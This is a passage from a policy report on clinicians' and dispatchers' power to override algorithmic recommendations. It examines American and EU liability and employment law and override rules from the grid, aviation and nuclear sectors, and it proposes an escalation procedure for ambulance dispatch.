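An employer's statement that staff may override an algorithm is good evidence of its policy but weak evidence that they can do so during a shift. UC Davis may have described its rules correctly, but if Beebe misunderstood them, the misunderstanding constrained her just as a real ban would have.

An operator who needs permission to override depends on somebody answering. A nurse who must consult a doctor has little practical authority at three in the morning if the doctor is in surgery. Even when the doctor is available, the nurse has to call and defend her opinion, while a needless test mostly burdens the patient. A tired nurse may follow the recommendation because it is easier for her.

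Overriding also takes time. In the Black Book survey, 57% of nurses said they had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, and 58% said they spent more time explaining their decisions to managers and other staff. A nurse with too many patients may not have time to justify each exception.

A lack of time can make the recommendation itself worse. Some hospitals use software that estimates how much nursing care patients need, based on nurses' entries in patient records. Cathy Kennedy, a vice president of NNU, said that nurses on understaffed wards can't keep those records up to date. The software then underestimates how ill the patients are and recommends too few staff, which leaves nurses even less time for the records. In the union's 2024 survey, 69% of nurses whose employers used such software said that its estimates didn't match their own assessments.

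Performance targets can change behaviour without anyone recording an override. In a Black Book poll of nurses, 51% said their employers used data from AI systems in performance reviews or coaching. To avoid being flagged, 52% said they had changed the order of care or the timing of their records, and 49% said they used workarounds to reduce alerts.

Staff may fear discipline that their employer wouldn't impose. UC Davis says it punishes only blatant breaches, but a nurse can't be sure how a manager will classify her decision if the patient gets worse. She also has reason to worry about lawsuits, since mock jurors judged doctors more harshly for rejecting advice that looked sound. Complaints like Beebe's have prompted bills to protect clinicians who override. Clinicians told the *Journal* that staff who expect punishment for overriding may also come to rely more on the software. Jeff Breslin,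 who trains nurses in Michigan, said that newer ones often trusted the algorithm over their own observations. Giving them more authority would help little if they no longer noticed when to override.

A third of the nurses in the Black Book survey said they had become less willing to report a near miss, meaning an error that could have harmed a patient but didn't. Hospitals need these reports to find out when a nurse caught a wrong recommendation in time.

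## Laws and bills on liability and the right to override

A nurse who overrides an alert can lose her job, and the patient can also sue her. Employment law governs the first risk and liability law governs the second, so a statute that protects her job may not protect her from a lawsuit. Courts still judge most claims against operators by the ordinary rules of negligence.

### Negligence when the operator knew the advice was wrong

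American courts, like the English ones Berz describes, take an operator's unusual knowledge into account. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, treats such knowledge as one of the circumstances that determine whether someone took reasonable care. A dispatcher who knows that hospital A has shut its entrance has a weak defence in pointing out that the screen still showed A as open.

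American judges sometimes weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would avert, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Judge Learned Hand set out this test in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. The test closely resembles the earlier threshold calculation. With the same illustrative losses, a dispatcher who chooses hospital A despite a 30% chance that it is shut looks careless. So does a dispatcher who skips a thirty-second call to A, whichever hospital they choose.

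If there was no time to call, the test favours a dispatcher who went to B and later learned that A was open. Jurors are supposed to ignore hindsight, but they may find that hard after seeing the injured patient.

Following common practice or an employer's rule helps a defendant but doesn't rule out liability. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios missed storm warnings and lost their barges. The court held the owner responsible even though most tug owners supplied no radios either. Courts defer more to custom in medicine, where a doctor usually has to do only what competent colleagues would do. If relying on software becomes part of that custom, a doctor who rejects the software's advice may find that decision harder to defend.

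Following an employer's order is generally no defence for an employee, although the employer may have to bear the cost. California employers must reimburse employees for losses that result directly from obeying orders, even unlawful ones, unless the employee believed at the time that the order was unlawful. An operator who believed an order was unlawful but followed it anyway may therefore have to bear the loss.

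### Sharing fault with the employer and the developer

An injured patient can sue several parties at once. The ambulance service is liable for its dispatcher's negligence, and for its own negligence if it let the hospital list go out of date or punished dispatchers for justified overrides. The developer may be liable for a careless design or for failing to warn that an entry on the screen could be hours old.

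In California, a jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault. Suppose it awards the patient $600,000 for medical bills and lost earnings and $400,000 for pain, and puts 50% of the fault on the dispatcher, 30% on the service and 20% on the developer. The patient can collect the entire $600,000 from any of them, but each owes only its own share of the $400,000. The developer could have to pay up to $680,000, and could then ask the others to refund what it paid beyond its share. The service is also liable for the dispatcher's share, so it could have to pay up to $920,000. This example ignores the immunities and caps on damages that some emergency and health services have.

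A superseding cause is a later act that relieves an earlier party of all liability. If the dispatcher's decision to follow the recommendation counted as one, the developer would owe nothing, and the patient would have to collect the whole million from the dispatcher and the service.

The superseding-cause defence is hard to win. Under California's standard jury instructions, the defendant has to prove that the later act was highly unusual, that it had no reason to expect the act, and that the harm was of a different kind from what its own conduct might have caused. A developer has good reason to expect that some users will accept bad advice, and a patient who arrives at a closed hospital suffers the kind of harm an outdated list would be expected to cause. An older *Restatement* adds that failing to prevent harm threatened by someone else's negligence is not normally a superseding cause,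 unless responsibility has shifted to the person who failed to act.

The defence is stronger when the operator has local knowledge. Few people would expect a dispatcher to follow a recommendation to send a patient to an entrance the dispatcher knows is shut, and a developer might argue that responsibility shifted to the dispatcher once they knew. But following the recommendation is less unusual if the service disciplines dispatchers for overriding the algorithm.

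Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* stresses that the law is narrow. The plaintiff must still prove causation, and the defendant can still present evidence on foreseeability and on other people's fault, including the operator's.

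### California's AB 2575

AB 2575 would have addressed both employment and legal liability. Assembly Member Ortega introduced it in February 2026, and the California Nurses Association and the Labor Federation co-sponsored it. Ortega argues that employers press health workers to defer to AI systems, and that those workers then risk blame when the advice fails, according to the April analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026).

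The 18 June version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) declares that workers providing direct patient care should be free to use their professional judgement within their scope of practice, meaning the tasks their licence or role allows. An employer could not retaliate against a worker "based solely on the worker's override of, or reliance on," the software's output, and a worker who faced retaliation could complain to the state's Labor Commissioner.

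The word "solely" would have made this protection easy to evade. A hospital that wanted to dismiss a nurse for overriding an alert could usually find a second reason, such as a late arrival or an incomplete record. The protection for reliance is also limited, because it covers workers who are using their professional judgement. A nurse who followed an alert she knew to be wrong would have trouble claiming that she was using hers.

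On liability, the bill covered anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the software. Defendants could not argue that a health worker's failure to override was a superseding cause, but they kept every other defence, including comparative fault. In a hospital case with the same figures as the ambulance example, the developer could still argue that the operator deserved most of the blame, and might reduce its share from 20% to 5%, but it could not escape liability entirely by pointing to the operator's failure. Because the superseding-cause defence rarely succeeds, barring it would have mattered mainly in cases where the operator knew the advice was wrong. Defendants would also have lost a bargaining point in settlement talks.

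The April version of the California Assembly's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026) required hospitals to tell staff that they could override the software. The June amendments appear to have weakened the bill by removing that notice and a list of the software's inputs, leaving staff the right to request a summary of how the system works. The loss of the list matters because people in the forecasting experiments made better use of their private information once they knew which inputs the algorithm had.

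A coalition of hospitals, physicians, health plans and other groups still opposed the bill. The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter to state senators dated 18 August, objects that health workers would gain "unrestrained authority" to override without review or supervision. It also argues that a hospital could be held liable if it responded to a clinician's mistake with discipline or peer review, in which colleagues assess the clinician's work. The coalition expected the disclosure rules to burden small providers most, and complained that the rules were written as if every tool were a modern AI model.

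The first objection seems overstated. The June text expressly preserved a worker's duty to meet the standard of care, and nothing in it stopped a supervisor from reviewing an override. The objection about discipline is more serious. Suppose a nurse dismisses a sepsis alert, and the patient turns out to have sepsis. The hospital says it disciplined her for poor care, and she says it disciplined her for overriding the alert. Both are describing the same act, so somebody has to decide whether a competent nurse would have dismissed that alert.

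Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026, partly for this reason. In his veto message, he objected that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards beyond that office's expertise, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that he also considered the "solely based on" test impractical, but praised the bill's goals and urged legislators to try again.

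Legislators could meet Newsom's objection to the Labor Commissioner by having a panel of clinicians decide whether the override met the standard of care before the commissioner decides whether the employer retaliated. As Nonalgorithmic points out, he gave no reason for rejecting the bar on the superseding-cause defence. Legislators could therefore pass that clause as a separate bill without contradicting anything in his message.

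The California Medical Association was part of the coalition against AB 2575. Later, on 9 November, the American Medical Association (AMA) resolved to seek laws that protect physicians from liability when they decline an AI tool's recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The AMA also wants vendors, manufacturers or distributors, rather than physicians, to be liable when a defective product harms a patient. AB 2575 contained no such immunity for clinicians.

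### What California enacted instead

Newsom signed AB 1979 on the day he vetoed AB 2575. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that he signed seven of the nine AI bills that unions had backed and vetoed two bills to protect health care workers.

From 1 January 2027, California's AB 1979 requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to preserve a licensed provider's independent judgement when AI informs a patient's care. These facilities also may not let AI do clinical work that requires a licence, or use it to direct unlicensed staff in that work, according to Hunton's *California Law Extends CMIA Protections to Health Care Chatbots*. Appointment reminders and similar administrative tools are exempt.

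The law doesn't specify whether a nurse may override an alert without asking. A hospital might require her to get a doctor's approval, as Beebe believed hers did, and argue that the doctor supplies the independent judgement. The nurse could reply that she is licensed too and the law protects her judgement within her own scope of practice. Regulators or courts will have to decide which steps are reasonable.

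AB 1979 also lacks AB 2575's ban on retaliation and its limit on defendants' arguments. Enforcement falls mainly to licensing boards. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) notes that the state's medical boards have jurisdiction over physicians' violations, and that a board can seek an injunction when a violation amounts to unlicensed practice. A nurse who loses her job after an override would have to rely on other employment laws.

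The law met less resistance than AB 2575. In early September, KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026), apparently describing AB 1979, reported that hospital groups, health plans and technology companies opposed it because its definition of AI was too broad. But World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, relaying the Mercury News, describes the hospital and medical associations as neutral. Physicians objected to earlier drafts until the bill's author narrowed the wording. Neither the author's office nor the nurses' union gave the newspaper an example of a current AI use that would be prohibited, so the law's immediate effect may be small.

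Two other new laws address some of the same issues. SB 503 requires developers to document intended uses and foreseeable risks, but they give the documents to the hospital, whereas AB 2575 would have let the nurse request such information herself. SB 947, which takes effect in July 2027, prohibits employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone based on software output alone, as Holland & Knight explain. This could help a nurse who is faulted only for a low score from a monitoring system. It would help less if a manager read her records and decided that she overrode too many alerts.

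### The federal Right to Override Act

The *Right to Override Act* (2025), U.S. Senate bill S. 2997, would protect the operator's job more strongly than either California bill. Senators Markey and Blumenthal introduced it on 9 October 2025, and the Senate referred it to its health committee. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

An employer that uses clinical decision software would have to adopt a policy allowing health professionals to override it "in a timely manner" when they judge this appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. A rule requiring permission before every override would be hard to reconcile with that wording. The right covers only decisions within the professional's scope of practice, so a nurse could not use it to prescribe a drug that only a doctor may prescribe.

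Employers would also have to train staff on when and how to override the software, and explain its inputs and limitations. A committee with at least as many non-managers as managers would meet every quarter to review the policy. Staff could report outputs they often had to override, and the employer would have to look for patterns in those reports.

The bill covers people who decide insurance coverage if they are licensed health professionals or work for a health plan. That might include some of the naviHealth staff who reportedly had to keep patients' stays within 1% of a prediction. The bill doesn't mention such targets, but the retaliation it covers includes giving someone a poor performance review or denying them a pay rise because they overrode the software.

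A worker would also have less to prove than under AB 2575. Complaints to the Department of Labor would follow the burdens of proof in an aviation whistleblower law. The worker would first have to show only that the protected act contributed to the punishment. The employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. Civil penalties could reach $76,987 per violation, or $769,870 for repeat violations. Workers could also sue for their losses, with statutory damages of $5,000 to $20,000 for each act of retaliation against an override.

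The bill's test is what the professional judged appropriate at the time, so the Department of Labor would seldom need to decide whether the override was clinically sound. This partly answers Newsom's objection to AB 2575, but it strengthens the hospitals' objection, because a nurse who sincerely but carelessly dismissed an alert might have a claim if her hospital disciplined her for it. The bill would be easier to defend if it required the professional's judgement to be reasonable as well as sincere.

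The bill's rules on override data also need work. The bill would bar an employer from sharing records of how often a particular professional follows or departs from the software, or a group's records if someone could reasonably infer who its members are. This would make it harder for managers to rank nurses by compliance. The employer could still review how the software performs, but on a night shift with three nurses, even anonymous figures might identify someone. The bill doesn't define "sharing", so it is unclear whether a safety team could send the record of an individual override to the supervisor who needs to check it.

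The U.S. Senate bill's ban on sharing override records has an exception for malpractice or negligence lawsuits, so a hospital might have to keep a nurse's override record from her manager but give it to a patient's lawyer. The bill explicitly gives no protection against such claims when a professional harms a patient by overriding, so an operator could keep their job after an override and still lose a lawsuit over it. The bill doesn't address developers' liability or protect employees from retaliation for following bad advice.

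### The European Union's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to build them so that the people assigned to oversee them can understand their limits, interpret their output and stop them safely. Those people must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI for dispatching emergency services and prioritizing emergency calls. This probably covers a system that sends ambulances, but less certainly software that only picks the receiving hospital. A program that follows fixed rules written entirely by people generally falls outside the Act's definition of AI, even if its hospital list is just as outdated.

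Article 26 requires the deployer, such as the ambulance service, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This would help a dispatcher given that role, but the service could give it to a shift supervisor instead, and the dispatcher would then have no clear right under the Act to override anything. Still, a duty to provide authority is stricter than a statement that the screen is only advisory.

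A deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and promptly inform the developer or distributor and the public authority that supervises such products. After a serious incident, it must inform the developer immediately, then the distributor and the authority. An ambulance service would hardly need to suspend the system because it listed one closed hospital, which the dispatcher can disregard, but it might need to if the system regularly directed critical patients to closed hospitals. The service would then need another way to choose hospitals, since suspending the software without a replacement could also endanger patients.

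These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses on the Act's own list, such as emergency dispatch, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

Developers and deployers that breach these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). The fines don't compensate the patient. The Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it, but doesn't specifically ban punishing an employee for an override.

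### Platform staff and defective software

The EU's Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as delivery and taxi platforms. Article 10 requires a platform to employ enough people to oversee its automated decisions and to give them the authority to override those decisions. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing that job. The directive gives member states until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law.

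The protection covers staff whom the platform appoints as overseers. If the app tells a courier to ride down a flooded street, Article 10 lets an overseer cancel the instruction without fear of dismissal, but it does not protect a courier who takes another street. The courier has to rely on the directive's other provisions, which forbid platforms to use automated systems in ways that endanger platform workers' safety or put undue pressure on them, and require a human to make any decision to suspend or close a courier's account.

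The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product and requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by defects, even without proof of negligence. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so the older rules still cover software already on sale by then. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

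The directive would be hard to apply to an outdated hospital list. It does not treat information itself as a product, but a manufacturer can be liable for a data service that its product needs to work, such as live traffic data for a navigation system, if the manufacturer controls that service. If hospitals enter their own status, the developer may not control the data. The patient could argue instead that the software was defective because it displayed a six-hour-old entry as current.

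Article 13 prevents a manufacturer from paying an injured person less because someone else's act or omission also contributed to the damage, so the dispatcher's mistake would not reduce what the developer owes if the patient succeeds. The developer would owe full compensation for whatever damage the law covers, though the patient's own fault can reduce the payment. In the California example, by contrast, the developer's payment for pain depended on its share of the fault. National law would determine how much the developer could recover from the ambulance service. The directive goes further than AB 2575, which would have let developers keep arguing about comparative fault. The developer could still deny that the defect caused the harm at all, and could use the dispatcher's knowledge of the closure to support that argument.

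### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who may override | Whom it protects | Who pays | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence law | Depends on the operator's job and employer | Injured people | Anyone at fault, and employers for their staff | Yes |
| California AB 316 | Not covered | Injured people | Developers and users of AI cannot blame its autonomy | Since 1 January 2026 |
| California AB 2575 | Direct-care workers within their scope of practice | Those workers, from retaliation, and injured patients | Developers and deployers could not plead a failure to override as a superseding cause | No, vetoed on 30 September 2026 |
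| California AB 1979 | Licensed providers must keep independent judgement, but the law sets no override procedure | Patients and providers' judgement, with no ban on retaliation | Existing liability rules apply | From 1 January 2027 |
| Right to Override Act (S. 2997) | Health professionals, including some insurance staff | Those professionals, from retaliation | Employers pay for retaliation, while professionals remain open to malpractice claims | No, only a bill |
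| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People whom the deployer assigns to oversight | People whom high-risk systems affect | Developers and deployers can face fines, with no compensation scheme | These duties apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Staff whom the platform assigns to oversight | Those staff, from dismissal and other mistreatment | National law decides | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
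| EU Product Liability Directive | Not covered | People whom defective products injure | The manufacturer, or in some cases the importer or another supplier | For products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

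## Operating rules for refusing and escalating

Several of these laws would let an operator override a recommendation, but they mostly leave employers to decide whom the operator must tell, how soon, and what happens if nobody answers. Power grids, aircraft, nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have had written rules on these points for years. Those rules mostly concern instructions from people or limits set in advance, so they need some changes to suit software.

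### Refusing an instruction on the power grid

Supply and demand on an electricity network have to match at every moment, so one company often has to instruct another. For example, a transmission operator, which runs part of the high-voltage network, might tell a power station to reduce its output. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards that govern these instructions in the United States and much of Canada.

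NERC's *Transmission Operations* (TOP-001-6) requires a power station to follow a transmission operator's instructions unless the action "cannot be physically implemented or it would violate safety, equipment, regulatory, or statutory requirements". If the station can't comply, it must inform the transmission operator. NERC's *Reliability Coordination* (IRO-001-4) applies nearly the same rule to instructions from a reliability coordinator, which oversees a wider area. Alberta's version, AESO's *Transmission Operations*, will use the same grounds for refusal from January 2028.

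The first ground for refusal covers instructions that can't be carried out, such as telling a station to raise its output when its only turbine has broken down. The second covers unsafe instructions, and is broader because it includes those that would damage equipment or break the law. Neither ground covers disagreement. A station manager who thinks another station should cut its output instead can argue the point, but has to comply.

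A company doesn't need permission to refuse an instruction, but it must be able to justify the refusal later. It has to keep evidence, such as logs or voice recordings, and a copy of the safety or legal requirement it relied on. This makes it harder to pass off a preference as a danger, because an auditor can ask which requirement the instruction would have broken. Under IRO-001-4, failing to tell the coordinator "upon recognition" of the problem is as severe a violation as refusing without a valid ground.

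TOP-001-6 also requires a transmission operator to use the stricter limit when two sources give different operating limits for the same equipment. An ambulance service could apply a similar rule when its screen shows a working CT scanner at hospital A but a nurse there says it has failed. If a patient needed a scan, the dispatcher would assume the scanner had failed until someone checked. This only makes sense if another suitable hospital is reasonably close.

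The same standard sets deadlines for dealing with faulty data systems. Control centres must test their backup data links at least every 90 days and start restoring a failed one within two hours. They must also tell the reliability coordinator and affected neighbours about unplanned failures of monitoring equipment that last 30 minutes or more. A company that fails to do so breaks the standard even if no accident follows.

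A person who gives an operating instruction can withdraw or replace it on learning that it is impossible to follow. A dispatch system will keep recommending hospital A to every other crew until someone corrects its data. A rule for refusing software recommendations therefore has to require a correction to the data as well as a notification.

### Pilots, reactor operators and platform workers

The American aviation rule that makes the pilot in command the final authority, 14 CFR 91.3, also lets the pilot depart from any of the general flight rules as far as necessary in an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action. The pilot doesn't need permission, but must send a written report if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks for one. A pilot who departs from a controller's clearance in an emergency must also tell the controller as soon as possible, much as the collision-warning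 rule requires.

American nuclear plants have a stricter rule. Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), a plant may depart from its licence conditions or technical specifications in an emergency only if the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure first.

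This rule requires permission before action, but approval may take only seconds because a running reactor must always have a senior operator in its control room. The psychiatric nurse in Missouri, by contrast, could reach the scheduling team in Nashville only through an app. The delay a permission rule causes depends largely on where the person who gives permission is.

The nuclear rules also require a plant that departs from its technical specifications to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within an hour and send a written report within 60 days. The first report can be brief because the full account comes later.

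On oil and gas platforms in American federal waters, 30 CFR 250.1930 gives everyone the authority to stop work or decline a task when there is an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately. Only the person with ultimate authority on the platform can decide that it is safe to resume, and that decision must be recorded in writing.

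A stop-work rule suits work that becomes safer when it stops. A dispatcher can't just stop, because the patient has to go somewhere. The rule would support the decision to refuse A, but the dispatcher would still need a rule for choosing another hospital.

| Rule | Trigger | Who decides | Permission first? | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: TOP-001-6 and IRO-001-4 | The instruction is physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment or legal requirements | The company that received it | No | Inform whoever issued the instruction, and keep evidence |
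| Pilots: 14 CFR 91.3 | An in-flight emergency that requires immediate action | The pilot in command | No | Tell the controller about a departure from a clearance as soon as possible, and write to the FAA if asked |
| Nuclear plants: 10 CFR 50.54(x) | An emergency in which no adequate permitted action is immediately apparent | A licensed senior operator | Yes, from the senior operator | Notify the NRC within an hour and send a written report within 60 days |
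| Offshore platforms: 30 CFR 250.1930 | Imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm | Anyone can stop work, but only the person with ultimate authority can restart it | Only to restart | Record the decision to restart in writing |

None of these rules makes people wait for remote approval while the danger lasts, and each depends on a condition that others can examine afterwards. But the texts don't show how often a junior worker dares to stop a job, and the nurses' accounts suggest that staff may not use authority they formally have.

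### Guidance for people who oversee AI

Guidance on AI is usually less specific. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the paper that describes the Polish employment service, lists four conditions for effective oversight. Operators need a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate the system's decisions, the authority to override them, and intentions that fit the role. They also need to be free to override decisions without fearing consequences from their employer.

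EDPS recommends training operators on examples of the system's failures and telling them how to respond to the most common ones. It warns that many organisations give staff no clear protocol for intervening, but it doesn't supply one, so organisations must decide for themselves whom an operator should call, how long to wait, and what to do if nobody answers. Those details are understandably missing from a paper that covers fields from welfare claims to aviation, but a dispatcher needs them.

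Developers' policies can leave the same gap. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including medicine and essential government services, without human review. A customer can meet that requirement by appointing a reviewer, but it must still decide what the reviewer may do when the software is wrong, which the grid standards specify in one sentence.

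EDPS describes a "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks an important decision, either by reviewing the first person's choice or by making an independent assessment without knowing it. An independent assessment reduces the influence of the first opinion. For example, a dispatcher who prefers hospital B on a hunch could describe the patient to a supervisor and ask which hospital to choose, without mentioning B. But if the dispatcher has heard something about hospital A, the supervisor needs to know it too.

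The paper also recommends auditing how far operators rely on a system uncritically. In its example, Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The EDPS acknowledges that this rate may reflect justified trust, so an auditor would also have to look at individual cases.

To keep operators alert when errors are rare, airport security software occasionally inserts a fictional weapon into an X-ray image, then tells the screener whether they caught it. An ambulance service could use false hospital entries in training exercises to test whether dispatchers act on a radio message that contradicts the screen. It shouldn't do this during real calls, because a dispatcher who missed the false entry might send a patient to the wrong hospital.

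Performance targets can make even a good procedure ineffective. EDPS describes Robodebt, an Australian system that issued debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without doing so properly, partly because managers put volume ahead of accuracy. A dispatcher whose employer measures calls per hour would have a similar reason to avoid any override that takes ten minutes to document.

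### Why a report needs an owner and a deadline

Reporting an error achieves little if nobody has to act on it. Philip Paxson, the driver whose family is suing Google over the collapsed bridge in North Carolina, did not know of the danger. Mahoning Matters reports that he was following Google Maps home from his daughter's birthday party on a dark, rainy night in September 2022. The people who knew that the bridge had partially collapsed in 2013 lived nearby and could only tell others.

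According to the suit, the resident who reported the collapse in 2020 did so twice, through the app's "Suggest an edit" feature. Both times, Google confirmed receipt by email, said her report was "in review", and took no further action. The suit also alleges that Google Maps still showed the bridge as passable in April 2023, six months after Paxson's death.

If these claims are true, the resident did everything the app required. But she couldn't tell from the emails who would check her reports or by when. With a name and a date, she would have known when to complain to someone else. Google would also have had a list of overdue reports, and somebody would have had to explain why this one was late.

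A developer can't act on every report without checking it, since a prankster could then get a busy street marked as closed. But Google could have warned drivers that someone had reported the bridge as closed, and removed the warning if the report proved false. A needless warning might delay a driver by a few minutes, which is worth risking when a missing warning can be fatal.

Other people may share responsibility for the death. The state highway patrol said barricades normally blocked the bridge, but vandals had damaged them and someone had taken them away. McGraw Hill's *Family Sues Google for Father's Death* (2023) notes that the suit describes the bridge as unmarked and unbarricaded. The family is also suing a local man and two companies it holds responsible for the bridge or the surrounding land.

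The family filed the negligence suit in Wake County Superior Court in September 2023, Fortune reported. A Google spokesman said at the time that the company was reviewing the suit. The news reports cited here cover the filing but no later ruling, so they don't show whether a court has accepted the family's claims.

### A procedure for the three types of conflict

An ambulance service could combine these rules into the procedure below. The last column shows which parts come from existing rules and which are inferred. The time limits are for emergencies in which minutes matter, and a service that schedules nurses could allow hours or days.

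| Step | Unavailable option | Unsafe option | Disagreement of judgement | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate action | Make a quick check if possible, then override | Refuse, and head for a safer option | Start following the recommendation and ask | The grid rules give the grounds for refusal. The quick check and asking on the way are inference |
| Person notified | The supervisor and the person responsible for the data | The same people, and an on-call doctor | The supervisor | The grid rules require notice to whoever gave the instruction. Choosing these recipients is inference |
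| Time limit | 30 seconds for the check, and one minute to give notice after overriding | One minute to give notice, and two minutes to wait for the doctor | Two minutes to wait for an answer | Prompt notice comes from the grid and aviation rules. The exact limits are inference |
| If nobody answers | The override stands | The refusal stands, and the operator chooses the nearest hospital believed to be suitable | Follow the recommendation | Compliance in a disagreement follows the grid rules. The other defaults are inference |

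The operator has to decide which column applies. A good test is whether they can state the fact behind the override in one sentence that someone else could check. "The entrance is shut" and "the scanner has failed" pass, but "B is usually better" doesn't. The grid standards similarly require a copy of the safety rule that the instruction would have broken.

If a supervisor orders the operator to comply anyway, the operator may still refuse an option that is unavailable or unsafe, just as a power station may refuse such an instruction from a human. If the two disagree on a matter of judgement, the supervisor's decision is final. In either case, the log should name the supervisor so that responsibility for the order doesn't fall on the operator by default.

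The log described earlier records what the screen showed, the operator's reason and its source, the decision, and a later check. It should also record whom the operator notified, when that person answered, what they decided, and when someone corrected the data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) recommends a comparable record for AI systems, running from the source data to the action and its effects, with an entry for every handoff between software agents. A call to a supervisor is also a handoff, so the log should include it. As in the nuclear example, the operator can give notice in one sentence and complete the log by the end of the shift.

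One named person on each shift should be responsible for correcting the data. Within five minutes of a report, that person marks the hospital as "reported shut", and within fifteen they confirm the closure or remove the mark. If they miss the second deadline, the supervisor takes over and the mark stays. NERC's two-hour limit is a precedent for setting a deadline, but the five- and fifteen-minute limits are inferences. Lasting gaps in the data, such as a missing field for entrances, go to a named person at the developer, with a deadline for replying.

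Every month, someone outside the dispatchers' line of management should review all overrides that relied on a closure or a danger, and a random sample of the rest. They should also review the random sample, proposed earlier, of recommendations that dispatchers followed. EDPS supports regular outside audits of this kind, but the monthly schedule and the choice of samples are this report's inferences. EDPS also advises organisations to look for faults in the system, such as too many alerts or inadequate procedures, before they blame an individual. The review should also check for missed deadlines for correcting data.

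### The ambulance case under this procedure

At 14:02, a crew at hospital A radios that the emergency entrance is shut. The screen still lists A as open, based on an entry from 11:10, and recommends it for a new patient. The dispatcher rings A, but nobody answers within thirty seconds. The crew's report is very probably right because they are standing at the door, so the dispatcher sends the new patient's ambulance to B at 14:03 and tells B to expect it.

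The dispatcher then sends one message to the supervisor and the person responsible for the data: "A's entrance shut, reported by crew there at 14:02, patient going to B." By 14:05, A is marked as reported shut, and the software stops recommending it to other crews. At 14:12, A confirms that it shut the entrance at 13:55. The dispatcher fills in the rest of the log once the patient has reached B.

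Suppose instead that A is open but its scanner has failed, and the patient may have had a stroke. The dispatcher refuses A, sends the ambulance towards B and calls the on-call doctor. The doctor may know that another hospital is better equipped to treat strokes, and can redirect the crew. If the doctor hasn't answered after two minutes, the ambulance continues to B. The service's list of dangers would need an exception for patients in cardiac arrest, like the one in Sacramento's rule.

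In the third case, A is open and fully equipped, but the dispatcher thinks B will treat the patient sooner. The ambulance sets off for A while the dispatcher asks the supervisor. If the supervisor agrees that B is better, the crew changes course. If nobody answers within two minutes, it continues to A.

The two-minute limit fits the earlier illustrative figures, in which either mistake in a disagreement does 10 units of harm and each minute of delay does 2. The expected harm from choosing without help is at most 5 units, reached when the dispatcher is completely unsure which hospital is better. Waiting more than two and a half minutes for an answer would therefore do more harm than the answer could prevent. Asking while the ambulance is moving reduces the harm from waiting, at least if both hospitals are in roughly the same direction.

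New York's fire department could make the cases in the first column exceptions to its flat ban on overrides. The ban would still apply to patients' hospital preferences and disagreements of judgement, but a crew that found the recommended hospital closed would know what to do.

### Would free overriding lead to more mistakes?

Some evidence supports the objection that people who can override without permission will do so too often. Car parts merchants reduced profits by overriding their software, and most of the bail judges in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

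But those merchants and judges were mostly making predictions, and the procedure gives operators no general freedom to override predictions. If a dispatcher merely thinks B is better and nobody answers, the ambulance goes to A. Dispatchers can act alone only when they report a fact that someone will check within minutes, which should discourage most invented closures.

Some reports will still be wrong. Suppose dispatchers report 100 closures, of which 80 are real and 20 are mistakes. With the earlier losses of 100 for arriving at a shut hospital and 10 for a needless detour, the total loss is 200 if dispatchers can override, 400 if they must wait two minutes each time for a supervisor who is always right, and 8,000 if overrides are forbidden. A service can tolerate a fair number of mistaken overrides before a ban becomes safer.

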